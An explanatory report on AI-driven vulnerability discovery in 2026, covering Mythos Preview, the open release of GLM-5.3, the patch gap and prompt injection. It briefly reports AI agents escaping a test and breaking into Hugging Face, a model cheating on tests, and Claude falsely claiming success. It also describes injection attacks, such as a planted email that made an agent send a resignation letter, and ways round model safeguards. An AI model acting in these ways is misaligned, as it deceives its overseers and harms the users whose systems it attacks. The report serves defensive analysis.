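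A safer programming language can prevent some flaws. Programmers have written most operating systems and browsers in C and C++, which let a program write past the end of the space set aside for its data or keep using memory it has already released. Attackers can use these mistakes to make the program run their instructions. Memory-safe languages, such as Rust and Java, prevent most of these errors by checking the program before or while it runs.

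Google's experience with Android is the best-known evidence. According to the company, memory errors made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019, 24% in 2024 and less than 20% in 2025. Their number also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, so the share did not shrink just because other flaws became more common. Google left most of the old code in place and wrote more and more of the new code in Rust. People kept finding and fixing flaws in the old code, while the new code added hardly any memory errors. In November 2025 Google estimated that its Rust code had about 0.2 memory flaws per million lines, compared with about 1,000 in its C and C++ code. The Rust figure is very uncertain because it is based on a single flaw, which Google caught before release, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

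Memory-safe languages usually let programmers bypass their memory checks, which is necessary when software deals directly with hardware. Mythos Preview found a memory flaw in one of these unprotected sections of a program that keeps different cloud customers' software apart. Programmers can also forget to require a password, which no language prevents.

### The prediction of April 2026

Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw lets an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that answers ordinary internet connections. The faulty feature dates from 1998, the year Ozment and Schechter's study begins, so people missed the flaw throughout the study period and for two more decades. Anthropic found it by running the model on OpenBSD about a thousand times, for under $20,000 in total,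 and the same runs produced several dozen other findings. Estimates that people have found most of a program's flaws can therefore be badly wrong when a new kind of searcher starts looking.

Even so, Carlini and colleagues predicted that defense would dominate in the long run, as it did with fuzzers, after a transition that "will be fraught". Defenders can direct more resources at their own code and use models to fix mistakes before it ships. Carlini and colleagues also argue that the number of classes of vulnerability is limited. In the short term, they think attackers might have the advantage, especially if AI companies release such models carelessly. Anthropic therefore first offered the model to selected defenders, in a program called Project Glasswing.

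The comparison with fuzzers is imperfect because a fuzzer only produces a crash. A skilled person then has to work out whether the crash is useful and build an exploit, which Mythos Preview can often do too. In one test, Anthropic's earlier model Opus 4.6 turned known Firefox flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. The test left out some of the browser's usual defenses, but both models faced the same conditions. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, say the model's ability to build exploits worried Anthropic more than its ability to find flaws.

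Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence from June, reached a similar conclusion. It combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit-building, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. The gain in finding flaws was less clear. Earlier models were already good at it, and the startup AISLE says a few small open-weight models also found several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's main advantages in finding flaws may be fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws matter.

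If older and cheaper models can find most of the flaws that the best model finds, defenders can start finding and fixing them without access to the best model. But defenders also have less time than they might think, because many flaws that attackers previously couldn't exploit are becoming exploitable.

### Whether the flaws are getting scarcer

Disclosures of software flaws were still rising in the spring of 2026. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 large organizations published, and found 142% more than the 2025 average in April and 262% more in May. We can't tell from this rise whether many flaws remain or almost none. Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in AI credits, so people were searching much harder than before, and a thorough search would produce a surge of disclosures at first even if the supply of flaws were limited.

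The better test is to search the same program repeatedly. Opus 4.6 had found serious flaws almost everywhere Anthropic looked, including in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Mythos Preview then found more flaws, and worse ones. In Firefox, Opus 4.6 had already found 112 genuine bugs. Mozilla judged Mythos Preview as good as elite human researchers but said it revealed no entirely new classes of flaw. That fits Carlini and colleagues' claim that the number of classes is limited, though one class can contain very many flaws.

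The clearest signs that flaws are becoming scarce come from curl, a program and code library that many other products use to transfer data. Before Mythos Preview arrived, curl's developers had made 200 to 300 fixes prompted by three other AI tools, according to daily.dev's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, received the first Mythos report in May. It listed five vulnerabilities, but only one was real, and that one was minor. Stenberg (2026) recounts in *curl up 2026 summary* that many people explained the result by calling curl one of the most scrutinized programs in the world.

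In the autumn, however, an Anthropic service called OSS Scanner, which searches important open-source projects for flaws, found one of the worst in curl in a long time. If someone uploaded data to a malicious server, the server could in principle run its own code on that person's computer. Stenberg thinks a real attack would seldom do more than crash the program, but the developers still rated the flaw "high", their second most serious level. On November 5 the service sent 45 more reports. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the developers confirmed five as minor vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs.

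One serious flaw found after a nearly clean scan could mean that the new service searched better or that somebody had added the flaw recently. Developers can't tell which from the number of reports. They would have to date each flaw, as Ozment and Schechter did, and compare searches that cost about the same. The curl team has also raised its standard for calling something a vulnerability, which lowers the later count.

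Serious flaws in curl seem to be scarce, but handling reports takes more and more work. The project received hundreds within a few months, all written with some help from AI, and Stenberg sees no end to them. The library's options combine in an almost unlimited number of ways, so a persistent searcher can always find another combination that behaves oddly. Most of these oddities would never cause trouble in practice, but people still have to read each report to find out which ones would.

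AI judgments of severity help less here than Anthropic's figures suggest. Experts the company hired gave the same severity rating as Mythos Preview in 89% of 198 cases. But OSS Scanner labeled all 45 of its curl findings vulnerabilities, and the curl developers accepted only one in nine as vulnerabilities. The two groups assessed different findings by different standards, and the curl developers also had to do the repairs. Eleven of the bugs still had no fix when Stenberg wrote. If AI speeds up finding flaws more than fixing them, human attention will limit how many get fixed.

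### Code that AI writes

AI affects how many new flaws enter software, as well as how existing ones are found. In 2021 Hammond Pearce and colleagues gave GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, 89 programming tasks, and about 40% of the 1,689 programs it produced were vulnerable. In 2025 the security company Veracode tested more than 100 models and reported a similar figure, 45%. Both groups picked tasks where a security mistake was likely, so the results don't show how often ordinary code has flaws. Neither gave the same tasks to human programmers, so the results don't show whether AI makes more of these mistakes than people do. Models have also improved a great deal since then.

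The number of new flaws depends on how much code people release, how many mistakes each line contains, and what share of those mistakes pre-release checks miss. If AI tripled the amount of new code and halved the mistakes per line, the number of new flaws each year would rise by 50%. If AI reviewers also caught half of the mistakes that checks now miss, the number would instead be 25% lower than today. Anthropic (2026) hopes that models will produce new software with far fewer security bugs, but the total could still rise if companies use AI mainly to release more software sooner.

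AI might also replace old code. In November 2026 somebody published a version of curl rewritten in Rust, reportedly for $8,600. A few years ago, such a project would have taken skilled programmers a long time. But Stenberg, in *Actual curl rewrites in rust*, replies that "writing code once was never the issue". Someone has to maintain a program for decades afterward. A rewrite in Rust would remove most memory errors, but it would also replace code that people have examined for years with code that hardly anyone has checked, so it might have more flaws of other kinds at first.

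### Old code, new code and abandoned devices

Code that nobody changes has a fixed number of flaws, and the OpenBSD studies show that people can reduce that number. AI should make this much faster, especially for widely used programs whose developers have money and staff. Progress will probably be uneven, because each better model may find flaws that earlier ones could not, so a program that passes a scan this year may fail one next year. This part of the risk seems temporary, though nobody can yet say how many rounds of searching it will take to remove it.

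New flaws will appear as long as people change software. Google has shown that developers can nearly stop one class of them, and checking code before release should reduce the others, though developers will have to pay for those checks every year. Carlini and colleagues' long-run prediction is plausible for organizations that run these checks, since they can examine new code before an attacker sees it.

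The supply of flaws is much less likely to run out in software that nobody maintains. Ablon and Bogart call a flaw "immortal" if it will stay in a product forever because the maker no longer issues updates. Better bug-finding helps attackers but not the product's owner, who has no fix to install. The number of these flaws may be fixed, but the danger from them grows as AI enables more people to exploit them.

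Long-lived devices make unfixed flaws a large problem. If a type of router or factory controller stays in use for 15 years and its maker supplies fixes for only the first five, then with steady sales two thirds of the devices in use get no fixes. Owners can disconnect them from the internet or put a filter in front of them, but the flaws remain until someone replaces the device. Replacements will have the same problem later unless their makers support them for as long as people use them.

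## AI hacking ability spreads from a restricted model to a free download

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because it could find software flaws and build working exploits for them by itself. By the end of August anyone could download GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that Anthropic's researchers considered nearly as good at building exploits. The dates are well documented, so people can compare how long the ability took to spread with what defenders achieved in that time.

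### A head start for defenders

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7 together with Project Glasswing, which limited the model to a few major technology companies. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls this "differential access", meaning that defenders get a capability before everyone else. The companies could use the time to fix software that many other people depend on. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), Anthropic's later study of the Chinese model, reports that participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Anthropic expected other developers to catch up before long, and warned in its April announcement that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe".

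The restriction applied to only one company's model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests, and skeptics cited by Epoch AI pointed out that its launch had not led to a catastrophe. In June, OpenAI made a specialized version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more permissive, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). The same month, Anthropic released to the public Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. But these were all closed models, so their developers could still watch for misuse.

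Anthropic predicted in May that models as capable as Mythos Preview would be widely available in six to twelve months. In late June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was making cyberattacks faster, larger and more sophisticated. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took the warning to mean that the agencies no longer believed anyone could keep AI hacking ability from malicious users.

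GLM-5.3 comes from Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI. When Z.ai announced the model on August 14, it said GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would delay publishing the parameters for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). Selected security partners got access first, much as in Project Glasswing. Baptista and Chen report that Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying an open release.

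*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary delay with the lasting limits at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organizations to register before using their most capable hacking models. Z.ai also added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. These apply only to the copies that Z.ai runs itself, so anyone could run the published model without them.

The hacking ability therefore took less than five months to spread, counted from the announcement of Mythos Preview. Anthropic had forecast a slower spread, but GLM-5.3 came out about three months after that forecast.

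### How close GLM-5.3 came to Mythos Preview

On September 17, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks. In a study Anthropic published on September 29, Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, but did not work on Claude models with their safeguards on. They also noted that defenders could benefit from GLM-5.3.

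Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3* (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version of the model, built a reliable attack on the Chrome browser for $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. Copies with the safeguards removed were already circulating online.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells access to models with stronger safeguards, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. But other testers also found a large improvement. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The security company Irregular tested the model on 13 simulated multi-step attacks based partly on real incidents. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that GLM-5.3 completed three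 of them at least once and refused none. Irregular had not seen a better result from an open-weight model.

Irregular also tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source code. Much of this code was evidently in the model's training data, because memorized code played a part in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Memorizing the original code can help a model detect a planted change, but it doesn't help the model find a mistake that was already in the original.

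Benchmark scores can also exaggerate practical ability. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests models on known flaws. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) points out that CyberGym's creators also looked for unknown flaws and got 759 crashes, but people who checked them confirmed only nine zero-days. An attacker without the skill to sort through about 84 crashes for each confirmed zero-day would waste a lot of time. Building a working exploit is a stricter test because the attacker can see whether it succeeds.

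### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers usually measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding how long ago a closed model first performed as well as today's best open one.

For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, which came out in June. The test had 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw or working out what an unfamiliar program does. The easiest need some technical background, while the hardest usually need an expert with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February, so it was four months behind.

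The lag was longer on a simulated company network with about 20 computers. An attacker has to complete 32 steps in order, and AISI thinks this would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI trusts this comparison less because it has fewer simulated networks than tasks. The networks also lack active defenders. A model that stalls may be bad at hacking or bad at sustaining a long project. In 2025 AISI had measured lags of six to ten months.

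CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also rated the model about equal to Opus 4.6. CAISI combines several tests into one score, on a scale where a 400-point lead multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points higher would solve it about 91% of the time. Combining tests reduces the influence of any single one but can hide large differences between skills. For example, SecureWorld's *Alert* reported that GLM-5.2 matched Mythos at finding bugs, but CAISI found it much weaker than Mythos at exploiting them. On ExploitBench, which measures how powerful an exploit a model can build from a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine, GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Mythos Preview 57%.

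In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3 on an index that Epoch AI compiles from many hacking tests. Lyptus Research, in a study described by The Decoder, instead measures how long a person would need to do the tasks a model can complete.

| Source | Open models | What the test measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Success on 70 separate tasks | 4 months |
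| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Progress through a simulated company network | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Combined score on several tests | About 4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's index of hacking tests | 6–7 months |
| The Decoder, on Lyptus Research | Open models in general | Length of task, in human working time | 5.7 months |

These figures do not show whether the lag grew or shrank between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, because different groups tested the two models in different ways. Barry's result also looks less alarming than Anthropic's, since six to seven months before the August release is about February, before Mythos Preview existed. GLM-5.3 may be close to Mythos Preview at building exploits but further behind in other hacking skills. Progress in the skill that an attack needs is a better guide to when that attack will become possible than average progress across skills.

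The difference in ability between closed and open models can also grow while the lag stays constant. AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of hacking tasks the best models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February it had revised the figure to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even that trend. With a lag of 5.7 months, the best closed models can complete tasks about 1.6 times as long as the best open models can if that length doubles every 8 months, and 2.3 times as long if it doubles every 4.7. Faster doubling would give defenders with early access a larger advantage over attackers who use open models, but no more time before a given ability spreads.

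Open models are also cheaper to use. At advertised prices, one attempt at AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, another open Chinese model, cost $1.19 but did not get as far. Lower prices let an attacker afford more attempts, and only one may need to succeed.

### The gap between publishing a fix and shipping it

Epoch AI tested what an unsophisticated attacker could do with GLM-5.3. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) examines the patch gap, the time between when a fix is published and when it reaches users. Mozilla develops Firefox in public, so anyone can read a fix before the updated version ships. Attackers can work backward from the fix to the flaw, which is still present in users' browsers.

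The researchers gave GLM-5.3 only information that was public when each version of Firefox came out. The model had 48 hours to build a web page that would copy a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker without the visitor clicking anything. It succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between September 17 and October 26. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. A criminal could have used the same access to steal saved passwords or the cookies that keep people logged in to websites. The researchers told the model the work was a security exercise, and neither Z.ai nor any other company providing the model blocked it.

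Setting up the experiment cost much more than $1,000 per attack. Ament and colleagues spent over $100,000 on the Firefox work, including early trials and a realistic offline environment, or more than $16,000 per version. A lone novice might not be able to afford that, but a criminal gang could, and it could reuse the setup for every later version.

GLM-5.3 needed a second, unpublished flaw to get past the other protections in the most recent versions of Firefox, in addition to the flaw it had learned about from the published fix. Ament and colleagues reported the second flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on October 27. That should make similar attacks harder until someone finds another flaw of the same kind.

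Similar attacks on Chrome failed, although the researchers spent about as much on them. They don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger model might succeed. The $20.40 attack that Anthropic reported does not necessarily contradict Epoch AI's result, because one reliable attack on Chrome is a smaller achievement than using published fixes to get into each new version of the browser.

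The patch gap exists because open-source developers publish changes early so that others can review and test them, then release many changes together on a schedule. Firefox and Chrome now release every week. Suppose that a fix is equally likely to become public at any time during the week and goes out with the next release. If attackers need two days to build an exploit, they have time to use it before the release for about 71% of fixes, and the average time across all fixes is 1.8 days. If they need only 12 hours, the average rises to three days. Daily releases would reduce that three-day average to three hours, and keeping each fix private until release would remove this part of the gap.

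Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship, move them from test versions to the final product faster, and avoid publishing fixes for several flaws at once if an attacker could combine the flaws. Mozilla could make these changes without any new technology, so the patch gap fits the definition of a transient risk. However, keeping a fix secret reduces outside review, and rushing it may break something else.

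Keeping a flaw secret also stops working once a fix ships, because attackers can find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the program, even without the source code. Anthropic has shown that Mythos can do this with Windows updates. From then on, the danger depends on how quickly people install the update. Browsers usually update themselves within days, but the software that runs a factory or a hospital ward may go unpatched for months.

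### The October disclosures and real attacks

In late October, people began to speak of "Black October" after a wave of disclosures of critical flaws, including PHP2Shell and one in GitLab, where developers store and manage code. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes about open models, describes an exponential rise in known vulnerabilities and cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the specialists who respond to break-ins were under strain. He thinks the strain shows that the system is working, since more people are now repairing the internet.

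The number of disclosures doesn't measure how much harm open models have done, because defenders with better tools also report more flaws. Lambert considers large cryptocurrency thefts a poor indicator of new harm, because cryptocurrency companies suffered them long before GLM-5.3. He mentions that Binance, a large cryptocurrency exchange, paused withdrawals at the end of October because hackers were suspected of stealing billions.

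The best-documented attacks that relied heavily on AI are older and used a closed model. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organizations, including health care providers and emergency services, and to demand ransoms. In November 2025 it described an espionage campaign against about 30 targets, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. The attackers got into only a few of the targets, and Claude's output sometimes included false claims of success.

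The public knows about these cases because the attackers used Anthropic's computers, where staff could see what they were doing and ban their accounts. Nobody can do this when criminals run an open model on their own machines, as security researcher Joshua Saxe points out in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*. Victims can usually tell that someone broke in, but often not whether an AI model helped, so the small number of known attacks with open models is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. Saxe also argues that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, so a private AI agent that helps with many tasks could change it more than a restricted model that is better at one.

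No obvious catastrophe occurred in the two months after GLM-5.3's release. This is evidence against the most extreme predictions, such as the podcast host Rob Wiblin's warning in April that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster". It is weaker evidence about the following year, because criminals need time to adopt a new tool and turn it into a business. An exploit is also only one step in an attack. As Lambert notes, someone using the Firefox exploit would still have to set up a malicious web page and get people to visit it.

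### Why good programmers make good hackers

Hacking uses many of the same skills as ordinary programming, so developers can't simply leave it out of a model, which may make access to it harder to limit. Finding a flaw requires working out what code does, as opposed to what its author intended, and programmers do the same when they fix bugs. Building an exploit means writing a program, running it, seeing why it fails and trying again. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically to hack, and that the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently.

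Z.ai similarly described GLM-5.3's hacking skills as "emergent". The model has the same base as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes every improvement to post-training, in which a developer trains an existing model further. Its coding also improved. KrASIA reports that GLM-5.3 ranked second on FrontierSWE, a test of difficult software projects, while GLM-5.2 ranked fifth. Abdullahi concludes in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that general coding models may develop offensive abilities sooner than people expect.

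But GLM-5.3 is weaker evidence for this than the word "emergent" suggests, because Z.ai also had the model practice finding vulnerabilities in controlled environments, according to Axios. Some of its hacking skill must have come from that practice, and nobody outside the company can say how much. A developer who wanted a less dangerous model could at least leave out such exercises.

The Chinese company Moonshot went further and removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous Kimi model had scored 33%, so filtering removed about a sixth of the 57.5-point gain. The rest presumably came from knowledge and skills that Moonshot wanted to keep, and removing those would have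 made the model less useful to programmers. Moonshot published the parameters in early November, so others can try to train the missing skills back in.

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests works poorly for a similar reason. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but none of 10 tasks that involved building an exploit. Security staff also build exploits, to check whether a flaw is serious, so the task alone doesn't show whether the user is an attacker. Users can also remove the refusals from an open-weight model.

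The link between coding ability and hacking ability will probably last. As long as companies want AI that can understand and repair complicated software, they will make AI that can also attack it, and more companies will do so as training gets cheaper. How much damage this causes depends on the software people use and how quickly they fix it.

### Restricting access or spreading the defenses

Before the October disclosures, Lambert wrote that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos as an open model in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month by then, and Lambert saw little evidence of much change. At the end of October, Lambert still largely held this view but was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. Lambert now expects companies to be forced into an expensive change in how they work with software,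 and gives more credit to people who predicted a period of instability.

Defenders found thousands of flaws between April and August, though Lambert's original argument assumes that those months made little difference. If GLM-5.3 did limited harm, one reason may be that Project Glasswing had already removed some of the flaws the model would have exploited. The outcome in the autumn therefore can't show what an open release in April would have done.

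Saxe opposes restricting either closed or open models, arguing in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026) that defenders outnumber attackers, have far more computing power, control the systems under attack and can check software before releasing it. Defenders may also gain more from AI than attackers do, because a skilled team of attackers can already get into almost any organization without it. Convincing AI-written phishing messages have been available for years without transforming crime. Attackers tend to avoid closed models, where staff can catch them, so restrictions on those models mostly hurt defenders.

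Saxe would therefore make the best closed models widely available, with monitoring and a rapid response to abuse. Saxe also wants American companies to release stronger open models. Otherwise, much of the world may depend on Chinese models, which could be running commands on its most important computers. Saxe admits that stronger open models would make attackers more capable but considers dependence on Chinese models a greater danger.

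This is a strong argument against keeping defensive tools from people who need them. It is less convincing as a prediction, because the advantages Saxe lists belong to defenders as a group, and a rural hospital running old software does not have a cloud company's computing power. The case for publishing model parameters is also weaker than the case for wide access to closed models, because nobody can take an open model back.

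OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to GLM-5.3 three days after its announcement. AI agents had recently escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In a post quoted in a traeai article, Brockman called that incident a preview of what "a typical threat actor" would be able to do within months. On this view, as on Anthropic's, defenders should urgently use the time before attackers catch up.

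Narayanan and Kapoor, who had warned that emergency powers over AI could become permanent, prefer to build resilience. They would put most defenses where attacks happen, in networks, mail systems and the software itself. These defenses protect people no matter which model an attacker uses, or whether the attacker uses one at all. The events of 2026 support them on one important point, since an American restriction lost much of its effect when a Chinese company published a comparable model. But resilience takes time to build, and a temporary restriction is one of the few ways to get that time.

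The two approaches conflict less than they seem to in the debate. Anthropic never claimed that Project Glasswing could stop the spread of this capability, and Saxe wants closed models to have monitoring and abuse detection. They disagree mostly about who should get early access. If only a few large companies get it, their products become safer, but the security staff of a water utility have no better tools than before. Giving more defenders access would help staff like these, but it would also make it more likely that an attacker gets access under a false name.

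### Who remains exposed

The head start was useful to large software makers but too short for them to secure their products. Mozilla had used Mythos Preview to find flaws in Firefox months before GLM-5.3 appeared, yet GLM-5.3 still broke into every version that Epoch AI tested in September and October. Part of the problem was the release process, which a search for flaws does not change. Mozilla closed one of the routes GLM-5.3 had used within weeks of the experiment, and a company with good engineers can keep closing such routes.

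Schools, hospitals and small utilities are in a worse position because they depend on others for fixes and install them slowly. Suppose a hospital installs updates 30 days after release. If attackers needed 30 days to turn an update into an exploit, this routine was just fast enough. If they now need two days, the same routine leaves the hospital exposed for 28 days after every fix for a serious flaw.

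Attackers took advantage of delays in installing fixes before they had capable AI. In March 2023 the maker of PaperCut, a program that manages printers, released a fix for a flaw that let outsiders run their own code on its servers. Attackers began exploiting the flaw in mid-April. In early May a ransomware gang used it against schools that had not installed the fix, according to an advisory from the FBI and CISA. Educational institutions ran about 68% of the American PaperCut servers reachable from the internet. A warning and a free fix were not enough to protect the schools, because someone at each one still had to install the fix.

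An industry commentator in SecureWorld's article expects cheap open models to do the most damage to industrial controls, security cameras, door locks and heating systems. These devices usually get less attention than office computers. Their owners often don't know which ones they have and rarely update them, and many of the devices no longer get fixes.

Five months is shorter than the annual budget cycle of most schools and hospitals. Even ten months would have helped them little unless someone else had used the time on their behalf, such as a supplier that updates its products automatically or a government that pays for replacements. Suppliers and governments can do this without access to a frontier model. In the meantime, schools and hospitals can reduce the damage with old measures such as backups that intruders can't reach, a second check when staff log in, and separate networks for equipment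 that can't be updated.

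## Prompt injection: a weakness that better models have not removed

A hospital that installs every software update promptly may still be open to attack if it uses an AI agent, a model that works with tools such as email or a web browser. In a prompt injection attack, someone puts an instruction into text that the agent will read, and the agent follows it as if it came from the user. Unlike attacks that exploit ordinary software flaws, this doesn't require a mistake in anyone's code.

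In a harmless demonstration in September 2022, Riley Goodside asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to translate a sentence into French. The sentence contained an instruction to ignore the model's directions and answer "Haha pwned!!", and GPT-3 did so. The next day, Willison (2022) named the problem in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*.

Goodside was both the user and the attacker. In indirect prompt injection, which Greshake and colleagues first studied in 2023, an outsider hides the instruction in a web page, email or document for other people's agents to read.

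### The comparison with SQL injection

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Websites use a language called SQL to request information from a database. Suppose a shop's website looks up customers by name, and its code inserts whatever the visitor types directly into an SQL command. A visitor who types SQL instead of a name can change the command, and may get the database to reveal or delete everyone's records.

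Programmers can prevent this with parameterized queries, which keep the command separate from the data. The program first prepares a command with a gap in it:

SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = ?

The question mark stands for the missing name. The database treats whatever replaces it only as a name to look up. If a visitor types an SQL command, the database searches for a customer with that name and finds nobody. This protection works whatever the visitor types and however often they try.

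In a language model, nothing separates commands from data in this way. Software joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the web page into one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then calculates how likely each possible token is to come next, given the whole sequence:

P(next token | instructions, request, web page).

Developers can put markers around the web page and train the model to disregard commands between them. This makes the model less likely to follow those commands, but it still can, because the markers are tokens in the same sequence as the page. Developers also can't stop the page from influencing the output, because a summary that didn't depend on the page would be useless.

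In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that this difference makes the comparison dangerous. He worries that developers who know SQL injection will expect a similar cure for prompt injection, when there may never be one. He prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a helper with real authority whom outsiders can always trick into misusing it. He therefore advises developers to limit what a confused model can do, and to avoid using one where they can't tolerate the remaining risk.

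Two weeks later, OpenAI compared the problem to online scams in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) and said it was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI had trained an AI attacker to test its own browser agent. In one test, the agent was supposed to write an out-of-office reply, but a planted email led it to send the user's boss a resignation letter instead. OpenAI sells the agent, so it had little reason to exaggerate the weakness. It still expects to reduce the risk substantially.

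These arguments show that language models can't be guaranteed to resist prompt injection, but not that attacks will often succeed. People also take in instructions and information through the same senses, yet an office worker rarely obeys instructions in a stranger's letter. Researchers have to measure how often models obey such instructions.

### Attack success rates in 2026

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out a harmful action and hid it from the user. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to cause.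 Real attackers seldom have this information, so the rates are probably higher than they would be in practice.

The number of successes rose in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of attacks. By the stock-or-flow test, this suggests a renewable supply of them. However, the organizers removed only exact duplicates, so slightly reworded versions of one attack could count many times. Such repetition also matters for training. Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may contain the same attack many times.

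Developers have nevertheless made clear progress against known attacks. In July 2026 Anthropic tested several models as browser agents in 129 scenarios, with ten attack attempts in each. Without extra safeguards, 31.5% of attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded, compared with 3.7% on its successor, Opus 5. The rate was 29.7% for the more capable Mythos 5 and 0.93%, the lowest, for the smaller Sonnet 5, so general ability doesn't explain the improvement. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded. The Decoder called this "a big deal" in view of OpenAI's statement.

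The safeguards, which Anthropic calls auto mode, use probes to inspect incoming text for injected instructions and a separate classifier to block actions that look dangerous. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) gives results for several kinds of work. In the table, a scenario counts as broken if at least one attempt succeeded. The coding and desktop tests used only the probes, while the browsing test used auto mode.

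| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Attempts per scenario | Scenarios broken without injection safeguards | Scenarios broken with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older attacker | 200 | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Operating a desktop | 200 | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Browsing | 10 | 10 of 110 | 0 of 110 |

The coding and browsing results differ partly because the attacks were prepared differently. The security company Gray Swan had trained both coding attackers on the same 40 scenarios it then used for the test, which no real attacker could do. For the browsing test, Anthropic reused attacks that people had developed against an older model, Opus 4.7. The zero therefore shows that the safeguards stop those attacks, but not that they would stop an attacker who adapted to the safeguards. In July, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported that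 four research teams had broken AI agents, including Claude for Chrome, in ten days.

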